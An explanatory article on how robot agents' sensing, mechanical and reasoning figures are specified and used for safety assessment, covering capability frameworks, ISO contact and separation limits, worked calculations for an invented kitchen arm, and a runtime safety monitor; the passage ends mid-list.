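# Specifying what a robot agent can sense, do and decide, and using the specification to assess its safety

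## Robots as agents and the figures that describe them

A robot agent is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses software to choose actions and carries them out with a powered body. Warehouse arms, driverless cars and humanoids that tidy kitchens are robot agents. A specification is a written statement of what such a machine can sense, do or decide, and under what conditions. For example, it might state that an arm can lift 2 kg, or that a camera can locate a person to within 0.1 m in a lit room. Buyers use specifications to choose a robot, and programmers use them to write software for it. Safety assessors use the same figures to work out how the robot could harm someone nearby and which limits on its behaviour would prevent that.

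The international standards body ISO (2021) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. ISO counts the control system as part of the robot. In 2026 that system often includes a large language model, so describing only the motors and sensors leaves out much of the robot.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

Robohub's *Anatomy of a robotic system* (2021) distinguishes robots from other powered machines by feedback, meaning that at least one closed loop runs from sensing to movement without human input. A remote-controlled car does not qualify because its driver closes the loop. In a robot, sensors take readings, software picks an action, motors carry it out, and the sensors then read the changed scene. Some sensors measure the robot itself, such as the encoders that read the angle of each joint, while others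 measure the surroundings, such as cameras and laser rangefinders. The two kinds can differ widely in quality. For example, an arm's encoders may locate its gripper to within a centimetre while its cameras miss a person standing behind an open cupboard door.

Most current robots run several loops at once, at very different speeds. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a framework paper from the group Grid Robotics, divides the work among three layers. The top layer is a planner, usually a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), which interprets the request, chooses the next step and checks whether the last one worked. The middle layer, a trained network or a library of ready-made skills, produces the motions. The bottom layer is a controller that drives the joints and keeps the body stable. The controller typically runs 50 to 1,000 times a second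 and the motion layer about 5 to 200 times. A large general-purpose model used as the planner may take from several seconds to tens of seconds per decision. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra issued robot actions directly in one evaluation, each call took 18.56 seconds, during which a controller running 1,000 times a second would complete more than 18,000 cycles.

The same paper follows the request "Find the red cup and bring it to the dining table" through the layers. The planner splits it into locating, grasping, carrying and placing the cup. It calls a perception module to find the cup, then a grasping skill, and then checks a new camera image before continuing, because a skill can report success when the gripper has closed without catching anything. For each call, the planner must therefore determine separately whether the lower layer accepted the request, whether the motion has ended, whether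 the cup is in the gripper, and whether that is what the user wanted.

The trained network in the middle layer is often a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motions. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes the first one, Google's RT-2, from 2023. RT-2 received a camera image and a question, such as what action the robot should take to move a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift. It returned a short string of numbers that gave the gripper's next position, its angle and how far to open it. After the arm moved a few inches, the model got the same question with a new image, and this repeated, sometimes dozens of times for one task. Google trained RT-2 partly on recordings of people using 13 remote-controlled robots to perform more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months.

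Google DeepMind's current robots divide the work in much the same way. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that breaks an instruction into steps and tracks progress, and a VLA that converts vision and language into motor control. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest VLA in November. Google DeepMind's product page for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* lists text as the reasoning model's only output, so another component has to turn that text into motion.

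Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement as two functions in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*. The planner, π(l | o, I), takes the user's instruction I and the observations o and picks a subgoal l in plain language, such as "open the top drawer". The VLA, π(a | o, l), takes the latest observation and that subgoal and picks an action a. It does this many times with the same subgoal, until a stopping rule returns control to the planner. The rule can be a timer or a detector that checks whether the subgoal is complete. For a timer, they recommend an interval of about 4 to 8 seconds, which limits the number of planner calls with little loss of performance.

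If someone reaches across the worktop near a moving arm during those four seconds, the planner cannot respond in time, so a lower-level component has to protect them. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* assigns this job to an event monitor, a fast component outside the three layers. The monitor watches the user, the body and the scene, and can slow or stop the motion by fixed rules.

Some robots lack the middle network. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected a vision-language model directly to a humanoid's library of skills. Developers also disagree about where one layer ends and the next begins. *HODAgent* (2026), which describes a system for the G1 humanoid, classes the whole motion package as the bottom layer, even though part of it generates trajectories. A specification therefore needs to state the control interface, the level at which a model commands the robot, because a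 layer's label doesn't reliably indicate it. This level can be anything from motor torques to named skills.

### Sensory, mechanical and reasoning figures

Sensory figures describe what the robot can detect: how far its sensors reach, how large their errors are, where their blind spots lie and how late their readings arrive. Lateness is easy to underestimate. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* defines the age of an observation as

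Δt = t(effect) − t(capture),

the time from the moment a sensor captures the scene to the moment the resulting action takes effect. It includes processing, communication, queuing and the motors' own delay, and so is longer than the computing time a model's developer would quote. If the age is 0.1 s, a hand moving at one metre per second is already 0.1 m away from where the robot's data put it.

Mechanical figures give the mass, reach, speed and stopping time of the robot's body, as well as the load it can carry and the force it can exert. Reasoning figures describe which tasks the software that chooses the robot's actions can plan, which instructions it accepts or refuses, and how often it makes mistakes in either.

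Sensory and mechanical figures are mostly physical quantities with units. Engineers can measure them with instruments and use physics to infer one case from another. For example, timing a stop with the heaviest load, at full speed and in the worst pose also covers the lighter and slower cases. No comparable law lets engineers predict how a language model will handle one instruction from how it handled another. A planner that handles "put the mug away" correctly a thousand times may still mishandle "clear up the mugs", and nobody can calculate in advance whether it will, so people have to test it.

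A robot agent's success rate depends on the set-up as much as on the model, so it can vary between laboratories in a way that a 2 kg payload would not. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects success rates ranging from 22% to 85% that different groups reported for GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 manipulation tasks. The model scored lowest when it commanded the gripper directly with a written recipe for the tasks, and highest when it had a small set of general tools and about a page of guidance per task. Hu and colleagues found something similar when they swapped one component at a time. Larger planners from Google's Gemini 2.5 family did no better than smaller ones at running a robot once all of them could reason before answering, although the larger ones did better on standard tests of vision-language models. A small VLA with extra training in the test simulator performed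 worst of three, probably because it had become worse at following reworded commands.

Makers state some exact figures for their reasoning models. The developer page for Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* gives an input limit of 131,072 tokens, the word fragments and image pieces that such models process. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* estimates that a context of that size holds roughly three minutes of dense memory from a robot's sensors. This limit matters for a robot meant to work all afternoon, but it does not indicate whether the model's plans will be good.

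Some components have both physical and tested figures. The component that detects people in camera images, for example, is usually a trained network too. Its position error is a length that an engineer can check with a tape measure. Like the planner, though, it also has a figure that only testing can supply, which is how often it misses a person entirely, such as someone in dark clothes half hidden by a fridge door.

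### The counter arm

The worked example from here on is the counter arm, an invented robot arm fixed to a kitchen worktop. Its figures are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. A language model interprets people's requests and may call five skills, and a lower-level controller drives the joints.

| Kind | Figure | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensory | Error in a detected person's position | 0.1 m |
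| Sensory | Intrusion distance | 0.1 m |
| Sensory | Error in the arm's own position | 0.01 m |
| Sensory and mechanical | Reaction time, including detection | 0.1 s |
| Mechanical | Stopping time | 0.3 s |
| Mechanical | Top speed of the tool | 1.5 m/s |
| Mechanical | Mass of the moving parts | 16 kg |
| Mechanical | Payload | 2 kg |
| Reasoning | Skills the language model may call | pick, place, pour, open drawer, hand over |

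The tool is the device at the end of the arm, in this case a gripper. The intrusion distance is how far a hand can reach into the monitored zone before the detector registers it. Reaction time runs from the moment a person becomes detectable to the moment the arm begins to brake, and stopping time runs from then until the arm stops. The arm keeps moving as before during the reaction time, so at top speed the tool travels 0.15 m before braking starts.

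The table has no error rate for the language model. The list of skills defines what the model may request, and an engineer can find it in the software. But how often the model would pick up the wrong bottle, or pour when it should have waited, depends on the model, its instructions and the kitchen, so the error rate would have to be measured in trials of the assembled arm.

### Declared, measured and enforced

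Two numbers on the same data sheet can deserve very different amounts of trust. The counter arm's payload of 2 kg, for example, is a declared figure, which the maker prints in the manual. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery, the manufacturer uses the "instructions for use" to inform the user of the machine's intended and proper use and of the precautions to take. But printing the payload does not stop anyone from asking the arm to lift a 4 kg casserole.

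The stopping time of 0.3 s is measured. An engineer loads the gripper with 2 kg, runs the arm at full speed, triggers a stop and times how long the arm takes to stop. The result is better evidence than a figure from a manual, but it describes only one arm, with its brakes in the condition they were in that day. If the brakes wore down, the arm would take longer to stop, but the data sheet would still list 0.3 s.

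The top speed of 1.5 m/s is an enforced limit. The controller reduces every faster command to that speed, regardless of the language model's output. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* puts hard limits on force and speed in the lower layers so that "safety never rests on the model's judgment only". European law calls such a mechanism a safety function, defined as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. An enforced limit can fail through a software fault or a bad speed sensor, so it needs testing.

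People can easily mistake a measured ability for an enforced limit when both concern the same behaviour. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is better than earlier models at noticing people nearby and can bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. Results on safety benchmarks support the claim, and the ability is useful. But each stop depends on the model recognising the situation and deciding correctly, whereas the counter arm's speed cap applies whatever the model decides.

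### Hazard, risk and bound

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical equipment, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". Its examples include crushing, cutting and fire. IEC (2013) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A kettle of boiling water in the counter arm's gripper is a hazard even in an empty kitchen. The risk depends on how often someone stands within splashing distance, how likely a spill is and how bad the burn would be.

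European machinery law uses the same combination. When the European Commission decides which kinds of machine should go through special conformity checks, it considers, among other things, whether an injury would heal, how many people are exposed and for how long, and whether they could get out of the way. The older EU *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) defines a danger zone as the space in or around a machine where a person is at risk. The counter arm's danger zone changes with the task, since a knife in the gripper makes the zone larger.

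A bound is a limit that the robot's behaviour cannot exceed as long as the stated assumptions hold. For example, the speed cap means that the counter arm's tool travels at most 0.15 m in any tenth of a second, assuming that the cap works and nothing else pushes the arm. This bound does not involve probability or depend on the quality of the language model, because it covers every order in which the model could call the five skills. However, it limits only distance, so the arm could stay well within it while slowly pouring boiling water over someone's hand.

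## Describing capability in a shared vocabulary

Some people in the robotics industry argue that safety assessment has to begin with descriptions of capability that makers, buyers, insurers and regulators all understand in the same way. A capability, in this sense, is something a robot can do to a stated standard under stated conditions. They argue for shared descriptions because the word "autonomous" has no fixed definition, unlike the kilogram, so readers of a data sheet can agree on what a 2 kg payload means but not on what "autonomous" means.

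Richard Grisenthwaite, chief architect of the chip designer Arm, argued in a September 2026 manifesto that companies use the same words for robots with different capabilities. GamesBeat's *Robotics Capability Framework* quotes the manifesto at length. One company's "autonomous" robot may need constant human supervision, while another's may work alone inside a fixed area. "Collaborative" can mean an industrial arm with a safety rating, a mobile robot that drives near workers, or a service robot that meets the public. An assessor who has only the label might wrongly assume that a supervisor is there to press the stop button.

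Engineers who install robots have the same trouble. In a statement Arm published, Jan Schneider-Kraus of Bosch Robotics complains that people often use the same words for a robot that did well in a demonstration and one that runs in a plant every day. His team has to work out what the maker's claim means for safety in the plant before it can plan a project.

Several kinds of shared description already exist. They differ a good deal in what a reader can infer from them.

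### Body files and ontologies

A common way to describe a robot's body is a text file in the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF), which comes from the open-source Robot Operating System. The file divides the robot into links, which are its rigid pieces, and joints, which connect them. Each link has a mass, a centre of mass and a shape for collision checks. Each joint has an axis and a set of limits, including its range of angles, its top speed and its maximum torque. Software locates the tool by chaining the joints together from the base outwards:

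T(q) = T₁(q₁) T₂(q₂) … Tₙ(qₙ),

where qᵢ is the angle of joint i and Tᵢ is a matrix that gives the position and orientation of one link relative to the link before it. By running through all the angles that the limits allow, a program can map every place the tool can reach. It can also put a ceiling on the tool's speed v:

v ≤ ω₁r₁ + ω₂r₂ + … + ωₙrₙ,

where ωᵢ is the top speed of joint i in radians per second and rᵢ is the greatest distance the tool can be from that joint's axis. A joint that turns at up to 1 radian per second, with the tool 0.8 m away, adds at most 0.8 m/s.

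An assessor could add up the link masses in such a file for the counter arm to get the total mass of its moving parts, 16 kg. The core format has no field for the 0.3 s stopping time or for how well the camera locates people. The limits in the file are only declared figures until a controller reads and enforces them.

A body file also doesn't describe what the robot can use its body for. Ontologies can provide some of this information. An ontology is a vocabulary of concepts and relations that software can reason with. In 2011 Lars Kunze, Tobias Roehm and Michael Beetz proposed the Semantic Robot Description Language (SRDL), which links a robot's components to capabilities and those capabilities to actions. For example, to hand over a mug, the counter arm has to grasp the mug and locate the person. Grasping requires a gripper, and locating requires a camera and software that finds people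 in its images. A program can follow these links from "hand over" to the parts list to check whether anything is missing.

IEEE 1872, a 2015 standard from the engineering association IEEE, defines more general terms, such as "robot" and "robotic system". Its approach to autonomy would remove much of the confusion that Grisenthwaite describes. The standard treats "fully autonomous", "semi-autonomous" and "teleoperated" as roles that a robot has while performing a given task. The same arm can be fully autonomous when it puts mugs away and teleoperated when it pours, so anyone who calls it autonomous has to name the task.

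Ontologies like these mostly support yes-or-no conclusions about parts and tasks. A gripper classed as able to grasp might still drop one mug in fifty. Ontologies also make it hard to show that a robot can't do something. Many robot ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which treats unstated facts as unknown rather than false. If the counter arm's description doesn't include throwing, an OWL reasoning program cannot conclude that the arm is unable to throw.

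### Capability levels and the Robot Capability Profile

Numbered levels add some indication of how advanced an ability is. The best-known European set appeared in the Multi-Annual Roadmap (MAR), which the association euRobotics wrote to steer public research funding. *Classifying the Capabilities of Robotic Systems* (Linjawi, 2020) explains that experts assign each application the levels it requires and each robot the levels it has reached, so that the two can be compared. The roadmap covers eight abilities, including perception, manipulation and decisional autonomy, and splits most of them into sub-types with their own scales. Decisional autonomy runs from 0 to 11, and a robot has a model of its surroundings at level 5 but not at level 4.

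Linjawi found the roadmap too technical for non-specialists, with too little on social abilities. She built a hierarchy called ToRCH (Toward Robot CHaracterization) that keeps many of the roadmap's scales and adds new ones. A developer answers 57 questions about a robot, and the scores form its Robot Capability Profile. For example, grasping is scored from 0 to 8 and object perception from 0 to 12. The questionnaire took about 10 minutes for the Kilobot, a very simple robot, and up to 40 minutes for the humanoid Pepper.

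One of the new scales matters a lot for safety because it covers how well a robot can locate people. As Linjawi notes, a simple industrial robot perceives people only as objects. The counter arm's person detector would be scored on this scale, but the score would reflect how mature the technology is, so an assessor couldn't recover the detector's 0.1 m position error from it. Linjawi left for later work the parameters that affect how well a robot performs each capability and a separate layer of the hierarchy that includes safety.

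To test whether different people would give the same scores, Linjawi asked two developers who had worked on the same Pepper robot to fill in the questionnaire separately. Their agreement was high, with a score of 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. They matched on 42 of 46 scores, but 31 of those matches were zeros, for things Pepper couldn't do. Of the 15 abilities that at least one of them scored above zero, they disagreed on four: grasping, holding, handling and acting purposely towards objects. One developer had scored Pepper as the factory delivered it, while the other had entered zeros because their telepresence project didn't involve handling anything.

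Either answer is reasonable in a description of the project, but the zeros would be a serious mistake in a safety assessment. Pepper still had working hands, and a software fault or a later update could set them moving. Linjawi concludes that users have to decide beforehand whether they are scoring the robot or the project.

### Arm's Robotics Capability Framework

Arm announced its Robotics Capability Framework, which has two parts, on 8 September 2026. The first part is a scale of six levels: reactive (RL0), deliberative (RL1), adaptive (RL2), contextual (RL3), cognitive (RL4) and self-improving (RL5). In *Arm brings the ecosystem together to build and define the next phase*, Henry compares this scale to the SAE levels of driving automation. The second part, which Grisenthwaite calls a capability view, records where in the robot the intelligence lies. It covers about a dozen areas, including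 perception, motion, manipulation, decision-making, safety and security. Arm does not intend the framework to standardise performance or design.

There are already many scales of this kind, and their level numbers don't match. *Levels of Autonomy for Robots* (Burmeister) ranks robots by how long they can work before a person has to step in, from 5 minutes at level 1 to 8 hours at level 3, where one operator oversees many robots. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Ciminelli, Ryu and Ghilduta) bases its levels on commercial viability, so a robot also has to do enough work to justify its cost. China has had a five-level standard for humanoids since 2025. "Level 3" therefore means little unless the speaker names the scale, and a shared vocabulary was meant to prevent this ambiguity.

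Other schemes use more than one dimension. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The two axes of robot classification* classifies body type and level of autonomy separately, so a humanoid and a wheeled robot can have the same level of autonomy. The OECD has published trial versions of separate scales of AI capability for nine domains, including manipulation and robotic intelligence.

### A profile for the counter arm

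The counter arm would probably be RL1 on Arm's scale, because its language model plans before the arm moves. It might be RL2 if the model also changes the plan when a mug slips. Neither label gives an assessor much useful information.

The profile below takes its areas from Arm's capability view and adds a condition and a basis for each entry. It applies only to fetching, pouring and tidying at a worktop in a home kitchen, under the supervision of an adult who is at home but may not be watching.

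| Area | Entry | Condition | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Locates a person to within 0.1 m | Lights on, person in view | Measured |
| Perception | How often it misses a person | Same | Unknown |
| Motion | Tool moves at no more than 1.5 m/s | Speed cap working | Enforced |
| Motion | Stops 0.3 s after braking starts | Load up to 2 kg, brakes as tested | Measured |
| Manipulation | Lifts 2 kg | Normal use | Declared |
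| Decision-making | May call pick, place, pour, open drawer, hand over | Skill list unchanged | Set in software |
| Decision-making | How often the language model chooses wrongly | This kitchen, these instructions | Unknown |

The two unknowns are probably the most useful entries, since they show which trials someone still has to run. Missing entries are useful too. The arm can pour, but the profile has no entry for sensing temperature, so the assessor should assume that it can't tell boiling water from cold. Throwing is also missing, but there the cautious assumption is that the arm might be able to throw a mug. An assessor should count on a protective ability only if the profile lists it, and rule out a harmful one only if there is evidence against it.

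The conditions need as much care as the figures. Edwards, McGuire and Redfield (2020), in *Establishing Reliable Robot Behavior using Capability Analysis Tables*, developed a simple way to record them. Each row of their table is something the robot should do, each column is an input, and each cell holds the condition that the input has to meet. For a Roomba vacuum cleaner, the row for driving amounts to

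battery charged ∧ warning light off ∧ velocity available ∧ previously charging ⇒ wheels move,

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". That is what an engineer needs to get the robot working. A safety assessor needs the converse, that the wheels move only if all of these conditions hold, because it rules out movement while the warning light is on. The formula doesn't imply this. In their text, Edwards and colleagues do treat the conditions as necessary, but to confirm it someone would have to switch on the warning light and try to make the Roomba drive.

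### Sophistication and danger

Levels rank robots by how sophisticated their behaviour is, which is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. Spider's Web's *Roboty dostały skalę od 0 do 5* (2026) points out that an RL0 robot can be very fast and extremely precise, with excellent sensors. Its typical example of an RL0 robot is a factory arm that repeats a programmed movement whenever a part arrives. If a worker steps into its path and nobody planned for that, the arm cannot come up with a different movement. A toy-sized companion robot might rank several levels higher but be too light to bruise anyone.

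The Multi-Annual Roadmap includes a scale for safe interaction with people. Level 0 is intrinsic safety, where the robot's construction makes it harmless. At level 8, safety depends on context, so the robot has to understand the situation correctly. Level 8 is the greater technical achievement, but most assessors would find level 0 much easier to trust.

The entries in both profiles and levels are minimums, because people mostly write capability descriptions to find out whether a robot is good enough for a job, but safety depends on maximums. From the entry "lifts 2 kg", a buyer can tell that the arm is strong enough for a 2 kg load, but a safety assessor can't tell how much heavier a load it could lift and drop on someone. Of the motion and manipulation entries in the counter arm's profile, only the speed cap is an enforced maximum. The stopping time can also serve as a maximum, as long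 as its conditions hold. An entry such as "adaptive manipulation" supports no bound, because it contains neither a quantity nor a condition.

Grisenthwaite anticipates part of this criticism. He says the same capability claim can carry different risks depending on the robot's body, its surroundings, its task, how it fails and who supervises it, so the framework attaches each profile to a use, an operating context, a human role and a set of expectations about assurance. He also accepts that a fixed factory machine may be useful because it is predictable and tightly limited, so a higher level isn't always better.

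This is a good answer to the objection about levels, provided that people use the whole profile and don't just quote the RL number. It doesn't settle the objection about bounds. Knowing that a robot will work unsupervised in a home kitchen helps an assessor decide which limits matter, such as speed near a child's head, but the assessor still has to get the speed elsewhere. Rubén Lirio of the testing company DEKRA, whose comments appear alongside the manifesto, wants the shared language to support tests and certification by an independent third party. Those tests could supply the missing figures.

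### Who writes the vocabulary

Arm has a commercial interest in how the industry describes robots. According to Henry, who runs its physical AI business, the framework will connect each level to system requirements such as latency, memory and where the computing takes place. In the same announcement, Arm estimates that the market for computing in physical AI will be worth $200 billion a year in the 2030s. If higher levels require more computing and customers learn to choose robots by level, companies that design processors will benefit. That doesn't make the levels wrong, but it is a reason to check whether a robot could do the same job just as safely at a lower level.

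Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, thinks a contest for influence lies behind the many rival scales. In an interview for *产业碎片化催生“通用语言”需求，Arm推出机器人能力分级框架* (李, 2026), Hu said that whoever leads the drafting gets a chance to build their own technical approach into the result. Arm's Dermot O'Driscoll told 李 that the company does not want to replace or compete with existing standards and hopes to bring their authors together. Grisenthwaite adds that Arm is well placed to do this because it doesn't build finished robots. That gives Arm less reason to favour one kind of robot body over another, but it has no bearing on whether Arm favours one kind of computing.

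The choice of vocabulary also affects the people who will work next to the robots. Arm invites robot companies, customers, regulators, insurers, safety experts, investors and researchers, among others, to help shape the framework, but doesn't mention these workers. Ianniello (2025), in *Robotic capabilities framework*, focuses on them, with a vocabulary meant to let roboticists and workers who know little about robotics plan a job together. Workers often know, for example, that people reach across the conveyor when a part jams, and an assessor needs to know that before deciding how fast the robot arm may move.

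## Setting limits from the figures for body and sensors

Many safety engineers would rather base a robot's limits on physics than on a description of its abilities. How hard an arm hits someone depends on its mass and speed, and how far it travels before stopping depends on its brakes, regardless of why the software commanded the movement. An engineer who limits speed and force in a low-level controller doesn't have to predict what commands the language model will send, as with the counter arm's speed cap.

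The most detailed rules of this kind are for factory robots. ISO published a new edition of its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpieces, program and surrounding machines. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared this edition with the 2011 edition. The biggest change for people who work beside robots is that Part 2 now includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification with limits for contact between robots and people. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can now be described as collaborative, because the same arm might be safe holding a sponge and unsafe holding a knife.

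The new Part 1 divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a manipulator of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. Every other robot is Class II, including the counter arm, which is too heavy and too fast for Class I. The class determines how reliable the robot's safety functions must be. Class I requires performance level b, or less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Class II requires level d, or less than one per million hours.

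Part 1 also defines safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. The counter arm's stopping time of 0.3 s was measured on one afternoon, and such a function would enforce it as a limit. If the application allows contact, Part 2 requires the company that installs the robot to measure the forces and pressures, and requires the instructions to state the contact areas and the effective masses.

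The standard doesn't cover consumer products for the home, such as the counter arm. But its formulas describe collisions and braking, which work the same way in a kitchen. For a robot that moves by itself near people, Part 2 offers two main methods: power and force limiting, which permits gentle contact, and speed and separation monitoring, which stops the robot before contact.

### Power and force limiting

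The limits on contact are based on pain. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace many of them to a study at the University of Mainz, which measured when slow, steady pressure began to hurt at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. For contacts shorter than half a second, the standard doubles the limits everywhere except on the skull, forehead and face. Pain usually begins well before injury, so the limits leave some margin before injury. However, the study included no children, which matters for a robot in a family kitchen.

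A robot's controller can't set the force of a collision in advance, but it can set the speed. To convert one into the other, the standard models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. A robot of mass m_R moves at speed v towards a body part of mass m_H, which is at rest and free to move. The flesh is the spring, with stiffness k. It compresses until both masses move at the same speed, v*, which follows from conservation of momentum:

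m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*.

At that moment the flesh is under the greatest force. The kinetic energy that the two masses have lost is now in the spring:

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring under force F stores energy F²/2k. Setting this equal to ½ μv², with F at its limit F_max, gives the highest permissible speed:

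v_max = F_max / √(μk).

The standard estimates the robot's mass as m_R = M/2 + m_L, where M is the mass of all its moving parts and m_L is the payload. For the counter arm this is 16/2 + 2 = 10 kg.

The values for the body come from a table in ISO/TS 15066, reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N, which doubles to 280 N for a brief contact. The reduced mass is then 0.566 kg, and the speed limit is 280 / √(0.566 × 75,000), or about 1.36 m/s. The chest has the same force limit and is softer, with a stiffness of 25 N/mm, but its mass of 40 kg means it moves away less easily on impact, so its speed limit is only 0.63 m/s.

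| Body part | Effective mass | Stiffness | Force limit, brief contact | Counter arm's speed limit, body part free | Counter arm's speed limit, body part trapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 280 N | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 280 N | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Face | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 65 N | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

The last column is probably the most important one for an arm on a worktop. A hand pressed against the worktop can't recoil, so its mass in the formula is effectively infinite, and μ rises to the robot's full 10 kg. The arm may also keep squeezing, so the force limit for the hand goes back to 140 N. Zanella and colleagues point out that the standard lowers the force limit for a trapped body part but still uses the mass of a free one. By that method the counter arm could move at 0.68 m/s towards a trapped hand, about four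 times the speed in the table. People often rest their hands on worktops, so an assessor should use the lower speed wherever the arm moves downwards.

Pressure limits can reduce the speed limits further. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) calculated a speed limit for contact between a KUKA arm and a person's chest. They used the pressure limit of 240 N/cm² and assumed a contact area of 1 cm². This allows a force of 240 N, which is below the force limit of 280 N. For the counter arm, it lowers the chest speed limit from 0.63 to 0.54 m/s. The permissible speed is proportional to the contact area, so a gripper edge touching 0.5 cm² would halve the limit to 0.27 m/s.

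All these limits apply to the relative speed of the robot and the person. If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and someone leans into it at 0.5 m/s, they collide at 1 m/s, well above the limit for the chest. The controller can reduce only the arm's half of that speed.

### Speed and separation monitoring

The second method avoids contact with a moving robot altogether. The robot has to stop whenever a person comes closer than the protective separation distance, S_p:

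S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The first three terms cover the person's and robot's movement, and the other three cover the sensors' limits. The standard assumes that a person walks at 1.6 m/s unless the system measures their speed. The terms for the counter arm, moving at top speed and then braking at a constant rate, are as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
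| S_h | How far the person walks while the arm reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1.5 × 0.1 | 0.15 m |
| S_s | How far the arm moves while braking | ½ × 1.5 × 0.3 | 0.225 m |
| C | How far a hand can reach in before the detector registers it | From the specification | 0.1 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's position | From the specification | 0.1 m |
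| Z_r | Error in the arm's own position | From the specification | 0.01 m |
| S_p | Total | | About 1.23 m |

More than half of the total comes from the person's walking. Assuming that the arm brakes evenly lowers the total. Svarny and colleagues made the same assumption for their KUKA arm and describe it as a slight departure from the specification's very cautious demands. If the counter arm stayed at full speed until the last instant of its stopping time, S_s would double and the total would be 1.45 m.

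Slowing the arm to 0.75 m/s, with the same rate of braking, cuts its stopping time to 0.15 s and the separation it needs to 0.74 m. A child running towards the arm at 3 m/s would exceed the assumed walking speed, and the arm at full speed would then need a separation of about 1.8 m.

Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues (2021), in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, work through the same formula for a faster-reacting industrial arm, the UR10e. They get 0.236 m before adding the two sensor terms, C and Z_d. Most of the difference comes from a reaction time of 4 ms and a stopping time of 100 ms. But they combine a speed of 5 m/s with a stopping distance of 5 cm. An arm that brakes evenly from that speed over 100 ms travels 25 cm, which would bring the total to about 0.44 m. Anyone using the formula should check that all the figures are for the same stop.

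In a kitchen, an arm that stopped whenever someone came within 1.23 m would rarely move. Svarny and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. Their KUKA arm repeated a pick-and-place task while a person reached into its workspace to swap objects. A depth camera tracked the person's joints. The arm was most productive when it ran at full speed with nobody near, slowed to 0.42 m/s when any tracked part of the person came close, and stopped only when the head came close.

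The counter arm could do the same. Suppose it slows to 0.5 m/s, just under the pressure-based limit for the chest. Slowing takes 0.2 s, so it has to begin when the person is about 1.04 m away. It can then keep working beside them, and has to stop only if their head comes within about 0.61 m. At 0.5 m/s the arm could still injure a hand by trapping it against the worktop, so the controller would need a lower speed limit for downward movements.

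A fixed speed cap depends less on software than speed and separation monitoring does, because it works even if the robot can't detect anyone. With monitoring, the limit holds regardless of the language model's output, but only if the detector detects the person. If the counter arm's detector misses someone, the arm keeps moving at 1.5 m/s, however carefully an engineer calculated the 1.23 m.

Cameras also tend to fail where they matter most, close to the arm, because the arm blocks more of the camera's view as someone approaches. Escaida Navarro and colleagues say this becomes a problem at roughly 50 cm. They recommend covering the arm with proximity sensors, for example electrodes that detect a nearby hand by its effect on an electric field. These sensors have a short range, so the robot still needs a camera.

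### Reachable sets and runtime monitors

The distance of 1.23 m always assumes the worst case, in which the arm is moving at top speed straight toward a person who is walking straight toward it. Usually the arm is moving more slowly or in another direction. A runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that observes the robot in operation and overrides unsafe commands, can instead use the actual positions and speeds to calculate reachable sets. A reachable set contains every position that the robot or the person could occupy within a given time, based on limits on how they move.

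Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a monitor of this kind called SARA shield. Other software proposes the robot's movements, and the shield checks them about 167 times a second:

1. It takes the next short piece of the proposed movement and adds a braking movement that would bring the arm to a stop along the same path.
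2. It calculates all the space that each link of the arm could occupy during this combined movement, allowing for errors in how well the arm follows its path.
3. It calculates all the space that each part of the person's body could reach in the same time. This allows for measurement error, delay and movement at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction.
4. If the two sets don't overlap, contact is impossible and the arm carries out the next piece. If they do overlap, the arm may continue only if its kinetic energy is low enough for the body part it might touch.
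5. If the energy is too high, the arm carries out the braking movement from the last check that succeeded.

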